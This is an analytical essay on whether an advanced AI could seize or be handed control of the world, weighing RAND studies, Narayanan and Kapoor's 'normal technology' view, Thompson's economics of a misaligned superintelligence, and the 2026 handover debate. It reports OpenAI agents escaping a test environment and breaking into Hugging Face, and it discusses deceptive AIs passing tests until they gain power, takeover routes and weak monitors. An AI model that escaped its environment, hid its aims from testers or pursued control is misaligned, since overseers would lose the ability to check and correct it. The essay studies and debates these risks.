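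An AI that seeks control also has the advantage in the last row. Anyone would recognise a plague that was killing most of humanity, but RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a central difficulty was establishing who was responsible.

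*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a government could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. It considers three drastic measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue AI. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that the first two measures would do enormous harm to people. This is consistent with his earlier finding, because humanity might be very hard to exterminate and still have no good way to remove an AI that had spread everywhere. However, the paper leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so it does not establish that people would be helpless.

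In other respects, control is harder to achieve than extinction. A ruler has to keep people working, settle their disputes and put down revolts, year after year. Someone who wants only to destroy needs to do none of this. Several governments have nuclear arsenals that could kill vast numbers of people, but none has gained control of the world with them. Evidence that a future AI could cause extinction would therefore not show that it could govern, and people could still be in danger from an AI that was proven incapable of governing.

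Seizing control of the world could even get in the way of causing human extinction, and vice versa. An AI that ruled through human officials and workers might have to keep them alive for decades, but their survival wouldn't mean they could regain their freedom. An AI that attacked people before it could do without them might cause a catastrophe, lose its data centres and leave the survivors in charge.

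The difference also affects what people should do. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which would help whether the danger came from AI or from people. These measures would make extinction harder to cause, but would do little to stop an AI that gained power by being useful. He also favours research on AI safety, but rejects a shutdown of AI development, arguing that it makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits. But someone can value the benefits highly and still think the risk too great. The size of the risk depends largely on the chance that an AI takes control, which the RAND team did not try to estimate.

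## The argument that capability is not power

Whether an AI could take control depends on whether its abilities would bring it power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep power from AI however capable it becomes. By "normal" they mean that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet, but will spread over decades and remain a tool that people control.

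### Tools instead of brains

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is roughly how well a system can do tasks, with power, which is the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate. They owe this power to the knowledge, tools and institutions that earlier generations built up.

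Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would lose control of AI in two steps. AI systems would first gain power by becoming more capable, then use that power against human interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful AIs the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capability to keep growing, but they want to stop it from giving AI systems more power.

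They would do this mostly with methods from other branches of engineering. Auditors would check systems before and during use. Fail-safes would put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers would stop any system that crossed a set limit. Each system would get only the access its task requires, a rule called least privilege in computer security. Designers would also make important actions reversible.

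They predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AIs what to do and supervising them. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because either the approvals would become a formality or less careful competitors would win. They expect market forces to encourage supervision, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

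Narayanan and Kapoor concede that markets worked less well for social media, where it is hard to trace harm to a product. A misaligned AI that hid what it was doing would pose the same difficulty. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large omission because governments that fear a rival may give AI power that no careful company would give it.

### Whether capability can acquire power

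AlphaFold shows that capability and power are different, since it predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person and controls nothing. But it doesn't pursue goals. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, discusses the writer Dwarkesh Patel's observation that the world's most powerful people are not its smartest. It points out that powerful people hire physicists, and that an AI could hire both people and other AIs. This is a good answer, though an AI would need some money and access before it could hire anyone.

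The comparison with prehistoric people also offers limited reassurance. People took many thousands of years to gain their present power because they had to invent the tools first. An AI would find the tools already made, and anyone with the right password can use many of them.

Obtaining passwords is itself a capability, as OpenAI's agents showed when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Limits on access work only if the system can't find a way around them, so they have to improve as AI does. But the agents' skill gave them power for only a few days, because OpenAI still ran the hardware.

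Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system has to do well at less important decisions before an organisation will trust it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, for example, would fail long before anyone let it run a factory.

Testing filters out incompetent systems very well. A system that misbehaves in 1% of tests has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing a thousand of them. But testing does nothing against an AI that knows it is being tested and behaves perfectly until it has enough power. If people initially think there is a 10% chance that an AI is of this kind, a thousand perfect results should leave their estimate at roughly 10%, because an honest AI would have produced the same results.

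Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They note that developers already test for it and can examine a model's internal workings, which an employer can't do with a new employee. Whether these methods are enough depends on how well they work on an AI that is trying to defeat them. If they fail, promoting systems that seem reliable will give a deceptive AI more power every year.

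### Defence with weaker AIs

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who work with AI. They say machines beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but few important tasks do. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the overall system.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true "by construction". If AI is always compared with people using AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement on the human side. In chess, people working with engines were once stronger than engines alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. The reply adds that AI has also overtaken people at predicting protein structures and proving theorems, which don't depend mainly on speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal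 technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call their worldview "almost tautological".

The comparison also leaves out misalignment. If the most capable AI is trying to take over, people can't count it as part of their team. They would have to rely on whatever other AIs they could trust, while their opponent would have copies of itself and anyone it could recruit.

Even so, people with weaker AIs would start with the advantage of far more computers, money and legal authority. They can also search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes one such effort in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). In October 2026, advanced AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and disclosing these flaws was part of an urgent worldwide effort to make software safer.

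A small gap in skill can still matter a lot. Suppose a system has 100 flaws that the stronger AI could find, and the defenders' AI has a 99% chance of finding and repairing each one. The chance that at least one flaw remains is 63%. If the attacker has to get through three separate systems like this, the chance that all three have a remaining flaw is about 25%. Extra layers therefore help weaker defenders, as long as the layers don't share flaws and someone responds when the first one fails.

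Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler, more reliable AIs could supervise more capable ones. A simple AI is easier to check, but it may not understand what it is supervising. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on one of the models involved to read most of the evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, both predictions are already false or soon will be. This goes too far on persuasion. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, but participants in those trials were asked to risk very little.

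### When a stronger AI would trade, tax or steal

If these defences fail, people might still have something the AI wants. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks what a misaligned superintelligence would do with people it could rob at will. He assumes that the AI cares nothing for human welfare, wants resources and chooses the most efficient way to get them. In his example, it needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

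Thompson makes the human position worse step by step:

| Situation | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishment costs people less than the theft would |
| The AI is too strong to punish, but has equally strong rivals | Takes a little, so that people don't move to a rival | People can leave, and the AI is patient |
| One AI dominates and nobody can leave | Taxes people, so that they keep producing | The AI is patient |
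| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance for zinc that people have not yet made | People produce only what they need to live, and the AI can wait briefly |

The third case is the closest to a takeover. Suppose the AI gets S in the first year if it takes everything, but only s in each later year, because people have lost the means or the will to produce. If it taxes them, it gets T every year. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year compared with one today. Taxing is better if

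δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S at 100, T at 30 and s at 10, the AI taxes people if δ, which measures its patience, is at least 0.78. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it doesn't age and can have backups. He therefore warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more destructive.

The result depends on s being smaller than T, meaning the AI needs people to produce the zinc. If robots could replace them and yield 40 a year, taking everything would bring in 100 in the first year and 40 in each later year, compared with 30 a year from taxes. No amount of patience would then protect people. A patient AI might even have more reason to replace them, since it would care more about the robots' future output.

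Thompson replies that even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave some work to them, because its own time would have more valuable uses. But people need land, energy and food, and the AI might have better uses for those too. Horses could still work after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them once they cost more to keep than their work was worth.

Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, people could pay it to stop. The more harm it does, the more they would be willing to pay. This argument is weak because people would have to offer something that the AI wanted and could not simply take.

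Thompson's model also assumes that each side's strength stays fixed. An AI that people can punish has a reason to trade with them, but trade may make it so rich and useful that they can no longer punish it. The model's "rational autocrat" has already taken over when it sets the tax, and Thompson argues that self-interest would limit the AI's cruelty even under slavery. His argument is therefore a reason to think extinction is less likely while people remain productive, but not that takeover is less likely.

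### Power that people hand over

Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards work only if people want to keep power from AI, but people often have good reasons to give it power. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal assistants that can take on continuing responsibilities. On 2 December it made them available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and they are on by default for large companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an assistant that notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or keeps finding leads for the user's growing business.

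Dots can sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. A separate feature, Wallet, lets users approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports OpenAI's claim that Dots can also make travel arrangements and debug computer systems. People give Dots access because the assistants are useful, so Dots don't have to hunt for passwords as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

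A comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Dots look like an attempt to build one. OpenAI's announcement isn't enough to judge how reliably they work, but such assistants make the rule of least privilege harder to follow, because they need access to nearly everything to be able to help with any task.

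Approval by users is a safeguard, but it takes more staff time as agents do more. If a company's agents asked for approval 10,000 times a day and each request took two minutes to check, the company would need about 42 full-time reviewers. It would probably let most requests through automatically. The lawyer Arthur Sidney calls the gradual transfer of authority that can follow "authority drift". In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), Sidney argues that for humans to have control, somebody must be present and have the relevant information, the authority to intervene and a practical way to do it, and must keep all of these as the systems change.

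Delegation removes several of the obstacles that sceptics rely on:

| Obstacle | An AI that seizes power | An AI to which people give power |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Has to break in or steal passwords | Receives them from users |
| Money | Has to earn, steal or launder it | Spends its owner's budget |
| Materials | Has to order them under a false identity | Orders them openly for a real company |
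| Trust | Has to win over strangers | Builds a long record of good work |
| Secrecy | Has to hide many separate actions | Has to hide only its aims |
| Time | Risks exposure each day | Becomes harder to replace each year |

The change in secrecy matters most. As Karnofsky noted, an AI that is simply helpful gives people little reason to suspect it. By the time it acts against its owners, they may have dismissed the staff who could do the work without it.

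Some obstacles remain. Factories take just as long to build, and experiments just as long to run, even when people want them. Power may also be spread among many AIs with different aims. Dots offer less protection of this kind than their number suggests, because one developer makes them all and a fault in its training could affect every one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that an agent that controlled almost every consumer device might accidentally do catastrophic damage, which is partly why they favour decentralisation.

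### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders disagree about how much authority people should delegate to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, and that the same reasoning would apply wherever AI prevented deaths better than people could.

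Amodei had said in February that society would want to hand life-critical decisions to AI, but also that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for people to keep control of the future.

Amodei answered on the day the report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do particular tasks. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*,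 2026).

The distinction is clear for a single car, but less clear for a government. Much of governing consists of tasks such as checking tax returns, awarding contracts and planning roads. A country could delegate each of these to AI for good reasons without ever voting to hand over government as a whole. Elected politicians would still have the legal right to take the tasks back, but they could do so only if enough people still knew how to do the work.

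Others openly defend a handover. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo writes that many people in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She quotes Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish this. A misaligned AI would have every reason to pass the test. If people mistakenly gave such an AI power and could not take it back, it would have taken over without seizing power.

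Ball thinks most people in the industry expect AI to take over running companies and governments because it seems inevitable, not because they want it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his main evidence against that expectation. Someone who held the view five or ten years ago, and had been told what AI can do today, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. Ball admits he could be wrong, particularly if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

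On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Such a limit would make defence easier, but every leading developer would have to observe it. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI companies have no good alternative to handing control to AI, except not building superintelligence. He considers every other plan he knows of either worse or too unstable to last. Competition makes this plausible, since a company or army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. But rules can change competitors' incentives, and many industries have accepted safety rules that no single company would have adopted alone.

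### Speed, scale and direction

The philosopher Dan Williams has some sympathy with the sceptics but thinks their best arguments prove less than many readers assume. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) discusses three predictions: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams argues that the strongest objections show at most that these changes will be slower, more uneven and less extreme than predicted, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

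Williams also notes that sceptics have a poor record of predicting AI capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so he thinks that sceptics must allow that they may be wrong and that governments should take that possibility into account.

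His description fits much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They accept that AI will become far more capable and take over much of today's work, but dispute how fast this will happen. If they are right about the speed, people will have decades to test AI systems and improve their safeguards. But a slow transfer of power can have the same outcome as a fast one, and people may find it harder to say when they should have stopped it.

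However, Narayanan and Kapoor also believe people can keep control for as long as they choose to, which isn't a claim about speed. Williams's three predictions don't contradict this, because AI could improve itself, surpass people and transform the economy while people still decided what it was allowed to do. But people would have to keep refusing some kinds of access even when an AI had earned their trust and a competitor had already granted that access.
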